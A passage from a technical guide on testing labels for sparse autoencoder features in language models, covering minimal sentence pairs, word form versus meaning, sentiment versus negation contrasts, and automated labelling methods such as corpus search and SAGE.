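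The tester could also read the feature's activation at a later token that all the sentences share, such as "empty". Karne used the last token of each sentence and found that it separated related sentences from unrelated ones more cleanly than an average over all tokens. A later token suits labels about the meaning of a whole passage, but it puts a word label at a disadvantage, because a feature for "court" may no longer be active when the model reaches "empty".

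### What else changes when a word changes

Even a one-word edit alters more than the chosen property. The table lists the most common side effects and a control for each.

| Side effect | How it can arise | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Token splits | A replacement such as "tribunal" may be several tokens | Use words that are one token in the model under test, or read the last piece |
| Word frequency | "Tribunal" is much rarer than "court" | Add one replacement that is rarer and one that is more common |
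| Length | "Cup final" has one more word than "trial" | Choose a one-word alternative, or lengthen the partner |
| Position | A longer opening moves the read position | Repeat the test after a neutral opening sentence |
| Fluency | Readers expect a court after a trial more than a hall | Compare how surprising the words are, and add odd sentences with no legal content |

Token splits matter because a feature may depend on a fragment of a word, as in the "coffin" example. They also limit how many pairs can be used. Scott and colleagues started with 190 candidate pairs for words with unrelated meanings. They then required matching tokens and positions, and clearly different next-token predictions, which left 66 to 86 pairs, depending on the model. Pairs need rechecking for each new model because models split text differently.

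To control for length, Karne matched each sentence with an unrelated one within three words of its length. Scott and colleagues controlled for position by comparing "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" with "cat" in "The mouse chased the cat". The word and its meaning stay the same while its position and grammatical role change, so the comparison shows how much those changes alone shift the model's internal activations.

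A model's own probabilities give a rough measure of fluency. The surprisal of a word is

$$s(x_t) = -\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

and it is high when the model did not expect the word. If "hall" has a much higher surprisal than "court" after "After the trial, the", a feature for unexpected words would be more active on "hall" and could look as though it disliked the word "court". Comparing the two nouns after "match" helps, because there the difference in surprisal is likely to be smaller. In BLiMP, this control is not available, since one sentence in each pair is ungrammatical by design.

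An irrelevant edit of equal size controls for side effects that nobody has listed. For the change from "trial" to "match", a good control is "match" to "concert", which also replaces one event with another but has nothing to do with law. Suppose the activation at "court" falls by 5 after the legal edit. If it changes by 0.3 after the irrelevant edit, the topic label has some support, but if it changes by 4.5, the feature probably responds to almost any change in the opening. The irrelevant edit must come before the read position, because later words cannot affect the activation at "court" in a left-to-right model. Changing "empty" to "quiet" after that position would make every feature look stable.

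With only one template and one pair of words, the tester can't distinguish "legal topic" from "the word *trial* occurred earlier". The tester needs other legal events, such as a hearing, an inquest and a sentencing. The non-legal events should include a concert and a lecture as well as a match and a game, because otherwise a feature that is suppressed by sport would look like a legal one. A second template might be "Once the {trial|match} had ended, they locked the {court|hall}". Four legal events, four non-legal events, two nouns and three templates give 48 inputs, which take a few minutes to generate.

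*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) gives some idea of how much a few familiar words can distort a test. It trains a classifier to identify parts of speech from SAE features, then repeats the training with random labels to measure how accurate the classifier can be by memorising words. Accuracy was 0.88 with the real labels and 0.54 with the random ones. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain the whole result, but without this control, the features would have looked better than they are.

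### Separating the word from its spelling

"The word *court*" is itself a group of rivals. The feature may respond to one exact token, to a string of letters, or to the word in all its forms, and some SAE features do track an exact string such as "terrestrial". The tester can separate these by keeping "After the trial, the" and varying the noun:

| Noun at the read position | The exact token "court" | The letters *court* | *Court* in any form | A court of law, in any language |
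|---|---|---|---|---|
| court | active | active | active | active |
| Court | inactive | active | active | active |
| courts | inactive | active | active | active |
| courtyard | inactive | active | inactive | inactive |
| tribunal | inactive | inactive | inactive | active |
| Gericht (in a German sentence) | inactive | inactive | inactive | active |

The predictions for "courtyard" assume that it is a single token. If the model splits it into "court" and "yard", the exact-token label predicts activity on the first piece.

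Translation is useful because other languages divide meanings between words differently. German uses "Gericht" for a court of law and "Platz" for a tennis court, so the trial sentence becomes "Nach dem Prozess war das Gericht leer". A feature for the English word "court" should be inactive on both German words, and a feature for courts of law should be active only on "Gericht".

A translation changes the spelling, the words and the grammar all at once. Serbian allows a cleaner test, because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed mapping converts one into the other. In *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), the same 30 sentences appear in both alphabets, so the tokens change but the words don't. The measure is the overlap between the sets of SAE features active at the end of each version:

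$$J = \frac{|F_1 \cap F_2|}{|F_1 \cup F_2|}$$

Across five Gemma models, the average overlap in active features was 0.58 for the same sentence in two alphabets and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. For paraphrases in the same alphabet, it was about 0.54. Many of the active features therefore don't depend on exact tokens. But overlap is measured over sets of features, so it doesn't show how any single feature behaves.

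In a study of labels, Karne selected single features that had labels about content and were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. Karne then checked whether these features were also active on other versions of the sentence. In layer 53 of Gemma-3-27B, they were inactive on 7.3% of English paraphrases, 25.6% of Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. The two Serbian versions differ only in script, so meaning cannot explain the gap between them. Karne suggests that the model was trained on less Serbian, and especially less Cyrillic Serbian.

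In a translation test of the court feature, activity on "Gericht" but not on "Platz" is strong evidence against a label about English spelling. If the feature is inactive on both, the topic label loses only some support, because the model may handle that content less well in German. Languages with plenty of training text are therefore better for this test.

### Tests on words with several senses

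In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested SAE features on the same word in different senses. They took 1,112 pairs of sentences from an existing dataset. The sentences in each pair share a target word, which has the same sense in half the pairs and different senses in the other half. For example, "space" has different senses in a sentence about astronauts in outer space and in "The space between his teeth". They chose target words that are a single token in GPT-2 small, placed each sentence in a fixed format, and found the SAE feature with the highest activation at the target word. Then they checked whether both sentences in the pair had the same top feature.

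An SAE that separated senses perfectly would have the same strongest feature in every same-sense pair and in no different-sense pair. The results for three publicly available SAEs were far from this:

| Model | Strongest feature unchanged, same sense | Strongest feature unchanged, different senses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 70% |

The strongest feature at an ambiguous word usually stayed the same when the sense changed. In Pythia and Gemma, a change of sense made hardly any difference, perhaps partly because some of the words are not single tokens in those models. Both columns matter because an SAE with random features would almost never have the same strongest feature twice, so it would look perfect on the different-sense pairs alone.

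These figures make word form a serious candidate whenever a labeller proposes a topic, but they don't show that features for senses are rare. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature may reflect something other than the word's meaning. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) looks further down the ranking and measures how much each feature contributes to the model's score for a word such as "bug". Features related to insects contribute more in one context, and features related to software in the other. Using eight features for each sense, the method predicted the intended sense in new sentences with scores between 79.8 and 92.3 in three models, better than a control with shuffled labels. A tester labelling a particular feature should therefore follow it across the pairs, whether or not it is the strongest.

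Minegishi and colleagues held the word fixed in every pair. Ait Hou and Hwa also varied it, which makes their design the closest published match to the court set. They used 407 ambiguous words from a corpus in which people had marked the sense of each word, and compared four kinds of sentence pair: same word and same sense, same word only, same sense only (using synonyms), and neither. They read the neurons at the last token of the target word and measured how similar the activations were. If $M$ is the average similarity for each kind of pair, the share due to word form is

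$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word}} - M_{\text{same sense}}}{M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{neither}}}$$

A positive value means that sharing a word makes activations more alike than sharing a meaning does. The value was positive in all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.29 in the late ones. Minegishi and colleagues similarly found that the strongest feature distinguished senses more often from about the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers onward. The same "court" result is therefore less surprising in an early layer, where the model has had fewer layers in which to combine "court" with "trial".

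Ait Hou and Hwa then tested SAEs and found that between 18% and 36% of the features active on these words did not distinguish their senses. An SAE with four times as many features gave nearly the same share. These figures may be too high because the features were read at the ambiguous word. In ordinary sentences, the words that settle its sense often come after it, so GPT-2 and Pythia, the two models in this test, can't use them at that point. In the neuron comparison, $R_{\text{lex}}$ fell more steeply with depth in BERT and ELECTRA, which use context from both directions. This is consistent with late cues being part of the problem, although those models also differ from the others in other ways.

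### Properties that cannot be varied alone

Some pairs are impossible to write. Karne notes that two texts can't have the same wording but different meanings, so no pair of complete texts isolates meaning. A single word can change its sense only if something around it changes, which is why "trial" had to become "match". *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) points out that some grammatical constructions also lack close minimal pairs, though such pairs work well for contrasts like singular and plural verbs.

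One way around this is to use several imperfect edits with different side effects. Any replacement for "court" changes the frequency of the word at the read position, but "room" is more common than "court" and "tribunal" is rarer. If the activation falls by a similar amount with both, a stronger response to rare or common words can't explain the drop.

Another way to build a pair is to change everything except the property being tested. Karne compared English sentences with Russian paraphrases, which differ in alphabet, language and wording and share only their meaning. The average overlap of active features was 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences in the same two languages. If a single feature were active on both versions of a legal text and on neither version of an unrelated one, that would be good evidence that it responds to the content. It would not show which part of the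 content the feature responds to, because a text about a trial, for example, also describes a public event, a dispute and a kind of meeting.

Sometimes two properties can't be separated. "Plaintiff" has no everyday synonym, so a feature that is active only on such terms could represent legal vocabulary or formal vocabulary. The tester can rule out both of these broad labels by showing that the feature is inactive on informal sentences about lawsuits and on formal sentences about trade. "Formal legal terms" is then the most precise label that the evidence supports.

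## Separating sentiment from negation when the two properties interact

Sentiment and negation are harder to separate than topic and word in the court sentences, where a tester can change either one and keep the other. Adding "not" to "The film was good" introduces a negation but also turns praise into criticism, so a feature that becomes active could be responding to either change. To separate the two, a tester can make the same edit to a sentence with a negative adjective, where "not" has the opposite effect on sentiment. The sentences, ratings and activations below are invented for illustration, except those from a named experiment.

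### Four sentences and three contrasts

| | Sentence | Negative overall sentiment | Negative word | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The film was good. | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| B | The film was bad. | active | active | inactive |
| C | The film was not good. | active | inactive | active |
| D | The film was not bad. | inactive | active | active |

Each label has a contrast, which is the average activation where the label predicts activity minus the average where it predicts none. If the letters also stand for the activations, the contrasts for overall sentiment ($S$), negative word ($W$) and negation ($N$) are

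$$S = \frac{B+C-A-D}{2}, \qquad W = \frac{B+D-A-C}{2}, \qquad N = \frac{C+D-A-B}{2}$$

A feature that follows one label exactly has a large value for that label's contrast and zero for the other two. Suppose the activations are A = 0.2, B = 5.8, C = 4.6 and D = 1.0. Then

$$S = \frac{5.8+4.6-0.2-1.0}{2} = 4.6$$

$$W = \frac{5.8+1.0-0.2-4.6}{2} = 1.0$$

$$N = \frac{4.6+1.0-0.2-5.8}{2} = -0.2$$

These numbers favour "negative overall sentiment". In this example, "not" raises the activation by 4.4 when the adjective is "good" and lowers it by 4.8 when the adjective is "bad". The sentiment contrast is half the difference between these two effects:

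$$S = \frac{(C-A)-(D-B)}{2}$$

Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one property depends on the other. If a feature's activation were a fixed amount for a negative word plus a fixed amount for negation, $S$ would be zero however large the two amounts were. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". "Not" can apply to any concept, so a model can't find the answer by adding what "not" suggests to what "amphibian" suggests.

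A positive $S$ isn't enough by itself to support the sentiment label. A feature that responds to either a negative word or negation, and is equally active on B, C and D, has three equal positive contrasts. A feature that is active only on C, perhaps because it responds to the phrase "not good", also has a positive $S$. In both cases, adding "not" to "good" raises the activation, but adding it to "bad" doesn't lower it. For the sentiment label, the tester should check that "not" does both, which requires $S$ to be larger than the absolute value of $N$. Swapping the adjective should also have opposite effects with and without "not", which requires $S$ to be larger than the absolute value of $W$. Reporting the four activations alongside the contrasts helps, since they show these cases directly.

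### Why one pair is not enough

Subtracting A from C gives the sum of two contrasts:

$$C - A = S + N$$

In the example, this is 4.6 − 0.2 = 4.4. A feature that responds only to negation, with $S = 0$ and $N = 4.4$, would give the same result. Comparing a positive adjective with its negation, such as "good" with "not good", therefore can't separate the two labels. The pair B and D separates them because $D - B = N - S$, which is −4.8 for the feature in the example and +4.4 for the negation feature.

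Swapping the adjective without using "not" has the same problem, because $B - A = S + W$. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) ran a word-substitution experiment on a sentiment classifier whose final layer uses only a few internal features. In sentences that the classifier called positive, they replaced a positive word with one that pushed the same feature the other way. These edits flipped the prediction 73.1% of the time. For example, changing "something likable about the marquis" to "something irritating about the marquis" lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.34. The edits changed the word and the meaning together, so they don't show whether the feature responds to negative words or to negative statements.

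### Reading at the adjective and the full stop

A and B are identical through "was", and C and D are identical through "not", so the tester has to read the activation at a later position. If the tester read it at "was" in A and B and at "not" in C and D, $S$ and $W$ would be zero for every feature, and only negation could show an effect.

The adjective is the first token at which the model has the information to tell all four sentences apart. It is a good place to test "negative word", but the sentiment of the whole statement may not be available there until a later layer. The full stop, like "empty" in the court sentences, suits labels about the whole statement, but a feature for negative words may be inactive there, so the tester should measure the feature at both tokens. Because "not" moves the adjective one position later, the tester can add a neutral word such as "also" to A and B to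 control for position.

Both positions appear to carry the relevant information. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's activations at the last token of a phrase whether "not" had come before it. The classifier was almost perfectly accurate by layer 4.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, traced how negation affects the last token of questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" The direct route from the negation word to that token had little effect, about 1.3% on their measure. In Gemma 3 12B, negation first affected tokens such as "the capital of" in layers 8 to 11, and these affected the last token in layers 22 to 25. A feature in layer 10 might therefore show the effect of "not" at the adjective but not at the full stop.

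Punctuation can carry the sentiment of the words before it. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a direction in the model's activations that tracks sentiment, then removed it while Pythia-2.8b classified film reviews that it normally classified correctly. Removing the direction at every token reduced accuracy to 62%, and removing it only at commas reduced it by 18 percentage points. In another test, they added irrelevant text after sentences like "John loves parties." With no extra text, the full stops had 0.29 times as much effect on the answer as the words before them, but with 22 extra tokens they had 1.15 times as much. When other text follows a short review, the full stop may therefore be more informative than the words before it.

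Checking that the model registers the edit matters especially for negation. Yoon and colleagues found that current models gave the same answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of the cases where they had answered the original correctly. But a repeated answer doesn't prove that "not" had no effect. In the six models Zhou and colleagues tested, the right answer was more probable than the wrong one on only 45% to 58% of negated prompts, yet adding the negation shifted the relative probability toward the right answer in at least 95% of pairs. The shift in probabilities is therefore a better check than the model's final answer.

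### Early sentiment units

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes the best-known sentiment feature, a single unit in a network trained to predict the next character of 82 million Amazon product reviews. Using only a threshold on this unit's final value, the researchers classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units. When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote mostly reviews with the matching sentiment.

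This accuracy doesn't show whether the unit tracks overall sentiment or just positive and negative words. On the same reviews, a classifier that used only words and short word sequences reached 91.87%. Positive reviews contain more positive words, and a few negated phrases in a long review hardly affect the total. The four film sentences are much less varied than these reviews, but they would directly test which of the two the unit tracks. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish three claims: that a feature predicts sentiment, that it can steer sentiment, and that the model relies on it to determine sentiment. The threshold result supports the first claim, and the generated reviews support the second.

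Tigges and colleagues found their sentiment direction using a few dozen adjectives, then tested it on 27 negated examples in GPT-2 small, including "You never fail" and "Don't doubt it". They compared the value along this direction at the negated word in layers 1 and 10. For words such as "fail" and "doubt", the value was negative in the first couple of layers and became positive after a few more. Between 78% and 100% of the examples flipped, depending on how they calculated the direction.

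We would expect this if the direction tracked the word in layer 1 and the meaning of the phrase by layer 10. But the comparison is between two layers for the same sentence, so it doesn't isolate the effect of negation. Comparing "You never fail" with "You often fail" in layer 10 would have done that.

Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, located the change by copying activations between runs of the model. Layers 0 to 3 carried the sentiment of individual words, largely regardless of context. Hatua expected the middle layers to combine the words with their context, but this happened mainly in layers 8 to 11. That seems later than the change Tigges and colleagues saw, perhaps because they measured a value inside the model, while Hatua measured effects on its output.

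Both results suggest that "negative word" could be the right label in an early layer and "negative overall sentiment" in a late one, but they may not apply to larger models. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) studies the same small model and presents it as a manageable starting point for work on larger ones.

### "Not bad" is only mildly positive

The table above treats sentiment as simply positive or negative, but most people would rather hear that their film was good than that it was "not bad". Suppose readers rate how negative the four sentences are, from 0 to 10, and give A a 1, B a 9, C a 7 and D a 4. The formulas then give $S = 5.5$, $W = 2.5$ and $N = 0.5$. A feature that matched these ratings perfectly would therefore have a word contrast almost half as large as its sentiment contrast.

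A positive $W$ is therefore compatible with the sentiment label. A pure word label predicts $S = 0$, so a clear reversal counts against it even if $W$ is also large. The tester can collect sentiment ratings from people who haven't seen the activations and compare the contrasts in the ratings with those in the activations. The tester could also use adjectives that "not" reverses more completely. For example, "The water was not safe" is about as bad as "The water was dangerous", and "not dangerous" is close to "safe".

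A feature for positive sentiment might be active on "good" but stimulated too weakly by "not bad" to reach its activation threshold. It would then be active only on "good", just like a feature for positive words that "not" switches off. Reading the activation at the final full stop of a stronger sentence, such as "The film was not bad at all, I loved it.", would help to separate the two kinds of feature.

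The model might represent "not good" as something like "bad", or it might only weaken its representation of "good". In the second case, a feature for positive sentiment would become less active, but a feature for negative sentiment might stay inactive.

Zhou and colleagues found evidence of both processes for neutral concepts. At the end of the prompt, the attention layers promoted some words related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas", in more than 80% of the examples. They suppressed some words related to the original concept in just over 30%. If sentiment works the same way, a feature for negative sentiment should usually respond to "not good". Testing a feature for positive sentiment on the same sentences would make the result easier to interpret.

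### Negation and the word "not"

A feature that is active on C and D may respond to the word "not" or to negation in general. "The film was never good" negates the adjective without using "not", so it separates the two labels. "The film was without charm" does the same with a different construction. "The film failed to impress" is less useful, because "failed" is itself a negative word. The reverse test uses a sentence that contains "not" but doesn't deny the adjective, such as "The film was not only good, it was short".

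Neutral sentences separate negation from sentiment. The negation label predicts a higher activation for "The shop is not open" than for "The shop is open", while the sentiment label predicts little change. A closed shop can be annoying, so a few pairs with even less emotional content are worth adding, such as "The lamp is blue" and "The lamp is not blue".

The most detailed evidence on single negation features comes from *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 350 pairs of short sentences in each of English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese, such as "He is happy with the price" and "He is not happy with the price". The English sentences use forms of "be" or verbs like "can" and "will", so each pair differs only in the word "not" (a negative with "did not" would also change the verb). While three models translated the sentences, they measured SAE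 feature activations at the negated verb or adjective. They ranked the features by how much negation raised their activation, steered each model with the top ones, and kept the one that performed best.

The three features responded to different tokens. The table shows some of the tokens that activated them in 150 negated and 150 affirmative English sentences. Each pair of numbers gives the count in negated sentences first, then in affirmative ones.

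| Model | Tokens on which the feature was active | Label from Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | "not" 132 / 0, "cannot" 18 / 0, "the" 23 / 3 | negation markers |
| Qwen3.5-9B | "not" 132 / 0, full stop 107 / 0, "the" 37 / 0 | negation markers and negated contexts |
| Llama-3.1-8B | full stop 83 / 0, "the" 19 / 0, "read" 5 / 0, "easy" 2 / 0 | tokens in negated contexts |

The model processes "not" before it reaches what the sentence negates, so the Gemma feature's activity at "not" is strong evidence against a label about overall sentiment. The feature was also active on the negation words of the other three languages, so it isn't specific to the English word. But in Chinese, it was active on the word 很 ("very") in 41 affirmative sentences and only 3 negated ones. In the affirmative sentences, 很 often appears where the negation word would go. So a rival label for Chinese,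 at least for some sentences, is "the word just before the predicate".

The label for the Llama feature is less certain. "Negation" and "negative overall sentiment" both predict activity at the full stop of "He is not happy with the price". Many of the other sentences are close to neutral, such as a French one about a father who isn't pruning a rosebush, so sentiment is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the feature was inactive at the full stop in 67 of the 150 negated sentences, and the design doesn't vary negation and the sentiment of the predicate independently. A useful next test would be to compare "He is angry about the price" with "He is not angry about the price". Activation at the full stop should be higher in the second sentence if the feature tracks negation, and lower if it tracks negative sentiment.

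Using equal numbers of positive and negative adjectives would also make the ranking step more specific to negation. The average effect of "not" is $S + N$ on positive adjectives and $N - S$ on negative ones, so the sentiment terms cancel in the overall average and only $N$ remains.

Steering with any of the three features reliably changed the translations. For English sentences, adding the feature's direction produced a negated translation in 84% to 97% of cases, and subtracting it removed the negation in 91% to 95%. The features therefore have much the same output label, even though their input labels differ. The researchers chose these features for this effect, so they aren't a random sample of negation features.

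Nguyen and colleagues leave words like "fail" and "lack", and prefixes such as "un-", for future work. The models they tested sometimes translated a Chinese "not willing" as "unwilling", and subtracting a negation direction reversed the meaning in 30 of 44 such cases. But the Chinese sentence contained an explicit "not", so this result doesn't show that the direction would respond to "unwilling" in an input.

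Yoon and colleagues tested more forms of negation, using "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means" in over 105,000 examples. They compared the model's activations at the last token with and without the negation, using only cases where the model had switched to a suitable answer. In Gemma 3 12B, the changes pointed in much the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to the mean change (1 would mean identical directions). Subtracting that mean change from the negated prompts restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. Questions about capital cities have little sentiment, so sentiment is a poor explanation for this shared direction. The average doesn't show how similar the four forms were, and a direction calculated from pairs may not match any single SAE feature.

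### Sarcasm and contrast words

Sarcasm, like "not", can reverse a word's usual sentiment. "Great, another three-hour film" is a complaint if the reader recognises it as sarcastic. A feature for "context reverses the word's usual sentiment" would be active on C and D, as would a feature for negation. This is a realistic rival label, since Hatua found that GPT-2 handled negation and sarcasm in the same late layers, apparently through a single mechanism.

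The feature might also respond to contrast words such as "but" and "however", because they often occur near negations in reviews ("not bad, but too long"). The six sentences below separate these labels, with every activation read at the full stop.

| Input | The word "not" | Negation | Reversed sentiment | Contrast | Negative overall sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film was not bad. | active | active | active | inactive | inactive |
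| The film was never good. | inactive | active | active | inactive | active |
| The film was not only good, it was short. | active | inactive | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| The shop is not open. | active | active | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| Great, another three-hour film. | inactive | inactive | active | inactive | active |
| The film was long but good. | inactive | inactive | inactive | active | inactive |

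The sarcastic sentence is the least reliable row. Some people like long films, and a small model may treat "great" as literal praise. A feature for overall sentiment would then correctly stay inactive. The tester can add "Conclusion: this film is" and check whether the model predicts a negative word next. If it doesn't, the row is weak evidence about the feature, and the tester should replace it with a more obvious complaint.

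## Generating discriminating inputs automatically

Writing pairs by hand is practical for a few features, but a dictionary can contain 16,384 or more. A program can instead search a corpus for suitable inputs, or a language model can write them. In both cases the activations come from running the network, so errors mostly come from choosing the wrong inputs or misreading the results. The sentences about courts below are again invented.

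### Searching a corpus for close negatives

A close negative resembles the activating examples but should not activate the feature if the label is right. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) uses sentence similarity to choose close negatives. Machine-written labels tend to be too broad, and close negatives reveal this better than other negatives do.

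A simple search of this kind uses a model that turns each sentence $s$ into a vector $\phi(s)$, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors. The program compares each activating sentence $s$ with every other sentence $t$ in the corpus:

$$\text{sim}(s,t) = \frac{\phi(s)\cdot\phi(t)}{\|\phi(s)\|\,\|\phi(t)\|}$$

It then keeps the most similar sentences on which the feature is inactive. For "The appeals court upheld the conviction on Tuesday", it might find "The tribunal upheld the ruling on Tuesday". The label "legal topics" wrongly predicts activity on this sentence, while "the word *court*" correctly predicts none.

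The similarity measure affects which wrong labels the search can expose. A search by meaning returns mostly legal sentences, so it can show that a legal-topic label is wrong, but it will rarely find a sentence about a tennis court. A search for shared words can find sentences like "The tennis court reopened on Tuesday" if the feature is inactive on them. If this search covers a large corpus and finds no sentences containing "court" on which the feature is inactive, that is good evidence for the word label. The tester needs both searches to choose between the two labels.

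A search that keeps only inactive sentences can't catch a label that is too narrow. Suppose a feature is active on every use of "court", but its label is "*court* in legal text". None of its inactive sentences contains the word, so the label is right about all of them. The tester also has to look for active sentences that the label excludes.

Because one feature can respond to several unrelated things, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also divide a label into components. They refine the label over several rounds with a tree-based method. They report that both changes improved the labels, and that testing on close negatives exposed biases in existing labelling methods. Components make failures easier to interpret. If a label had the components "court rulings" and "tennis", a close negative about a ruling could count against the first without affecting the second.

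### Similar images with weak activation

Properties that occur together cause the same problem in image models. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend et al., 2026) describes a feature whose most strongly activating images almost all show a spider. Standard methods labeled it "spider" or "garden spider", but images of spiders activated it only weakly. One of its top images shows a web with no spider, and "spider web" was a much better label.

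Their method finds a partner for each strongly activating image $x^+$. It uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space, and picks the most similar image on which the feature's activation $a$ is below its average $\mu$:

$$x^- = \underset{x:\;a(x)<\mu}{\arg\max}\;\; \phi(x^+)\cdot\phi(x)$$

For the spider-web feature, the partners showed spiders and insects without webs.

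These partners can help a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, propose labels. Bouanani and colleagues showed such models nine activating images and nine partners, and asked what only the activating images had in common. For 200 features with three labels each, this gave an average of 529 different labels, compared with 390 when the models saw only activating images. The new labels also predicted activations better for all but one of the models tested. More varied labels should mean that fewer features share the same label, as the 101 features called "plural nouns" did.

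The partners can also help to choose among existing labels. The method subtracts from each activating image's vector the part that it shares with its partner:

$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\,\big(\phi(x^+)\cdot\phi(x^-)\big)\,\phi(x^-)$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how much of the shared part the method subtracts, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The method combines the results for 30 images, giving more weight to those with higher activations, and picks the label whose text vector is closest.

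To test a label, Bouanani and colleagues had an image generator draw pictures of it and measured the feature's average activation on them, as a percentage of its maximum on real images. For features from one SAE, the average was 57.2% with full subtraction and 50.4% with SemanticLens, an earlier method that uses only activating images. For a second SAE and for neurons in two other networks, the gains were between 1.8 and 6.2 percentage points. But a label that is too narrow can do well on this test, because all the pictures fit the label. On another measure, which covers weak activations as well as strong ones, a method without partner images did better.

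Subtraction can also remove the property that the label should describe. One feature responded to elephants, and its partner images showed other animals in the same habitat. Subtracting what the images shared removed most of the information about animals, and the method chose "elephant tree", which is a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it chose "African elephant".

This problem gets worse as the partner becomes more similar. If the vectors have length 1 and similarity $s$, full subtraction leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{1-s^2}$. In a test on skin photographs, the average similarity was 0.96, which leaves about 0.28 of the original length, and much of that may be noise. Full subtraction did worse than SemanticLens at choosing from a list of diagnoses. The best result in this test came from $\gamma = 0.5$ with labels that a vision-language model wrote after seeing both kinds of image.

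The same could happen with text. If a feature tracks legal topics, subtracting what its sentences share with other legal sentences would remove the evidence for the right label. It is safer to use the partners as test inputs and compare their activations directly.

### Testing each label on text written to fit it

A language model can write test inputs instead of searching for them, and use the results to decide what to try next. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for SAE features. It starts with the ten texts that most strongly activate a feature on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with machine-written labels. GPT-5 reads these texts and proposes four labels. For each label, it writes a text that should strongly activate the feature if the label is right. The program runs the target model on this text, and GPT-5 reads the activations and chooses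 one of four responses.

| Response | When GPT-5 chooses it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The activation is strong, as predicted | The label is kept |
| Reject | Repeated tests fail | The label is dropped |
| Refine | The result partly fits | GPT-5 rewrites the label and the text |
| Refute | The result contradicts the prediction | GPT-5 keeps the label and tries a different text |

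Despite the name "Refute", the label survives. When every label has been accepted or rejected, or the turns run out, GPT-5 reviews the evidence, can ask for more tests, and writes a final description.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on ten random features from each of four layers in three models. They compared its labels with those from Neuronpedia's method. Both methods used GPT-5. Generative accuracy is the share of new texts, written from the label, that raise the feature's activation above half its highest value on the original ten texts. Predictive accuracy is the correlation between the feature's real activations on other texts and the activations a language model predicts from the label. The table gives averages over the four layers.

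| Model | Generative, Neuronpedia | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, Neuronpedia | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy improved far more than predictive accuracy. We would expect this because SAGE keeps a label if GPT-5 can use it to write activating text, which is almost what generative accuracy measures. A label that is too narrow also scores well. If a feature is active on all court reports, texts written from the label "supreme court rulings" will activate it every time.

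SAGE's main weakness for choosing between rival labels is that it tests each label on text that should activate the feature if the label is right. Suppose a feature is active only on "court" in legal text. To test "the word *court*", GPT-5 might write "The court adjourned after lunch", and to test "legal topics", "The court convicted him of fraud". The feature is active on both sentences, so GPT-5 accepts both labels, although both are too broad. SAGE may then describe the feature as having two meanings, even though the tests never separated the labels. Participants in Wason's experiment made the same mistake when they tested "increasing by 2" only with triples that fit it.

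SAGE sometimes runs tests that separate rival labels. Its prompts call for at least one hypothesis about what should *not* activate the feature, and the review step can request negative examples. Neuronpedia labeled one Qwen3-4B feature "English negative contractions using 'n't'". Texts with "won't" and "don't" gave zero activation, so SAGE narrowed the label to "can't". These texts were ordinary examples of the broad label, but the narrow label excludes them, so they could separate the two.

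For a feature in Gemma-2-2B, the rival labels were "locks in computer code" and "the word *lock*". In several programming languages, the feature was active on code that stops two processes from using the same data at once. It was inactive on "He turned the lock on the door", which rules out the second label, and on "Sherlock", which rules out a label about the letters "lock".

A third case, from GPT-OSS-20B, again involves a choice between a topic label and a word label. The Neuronpedia label described land-based habitats, animals and planets, and SAGE replaced it with a label for the word "terrestrial" and its fragments. SAGE also recorded weak activation on "aquatic" when the two words appeared in the same list. Han and colleagues give no test sentences for this case. The obvious test would be a text about land animals without the word "terrestrial", which should activate the feature if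 the topic label is right but not if the word label is.

A small change to the system would make such tests routine. It could show GPT-5 two labels and ask for one text on which only the first predicts activity and another on which only the second does. Starting with more labels is less likely to help. In a separate comparison, raising the number of initial labels from five to fifteen increased predictive accuracy only from 0.648 to 0.667.

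### Inserting trigger words into unrelated text

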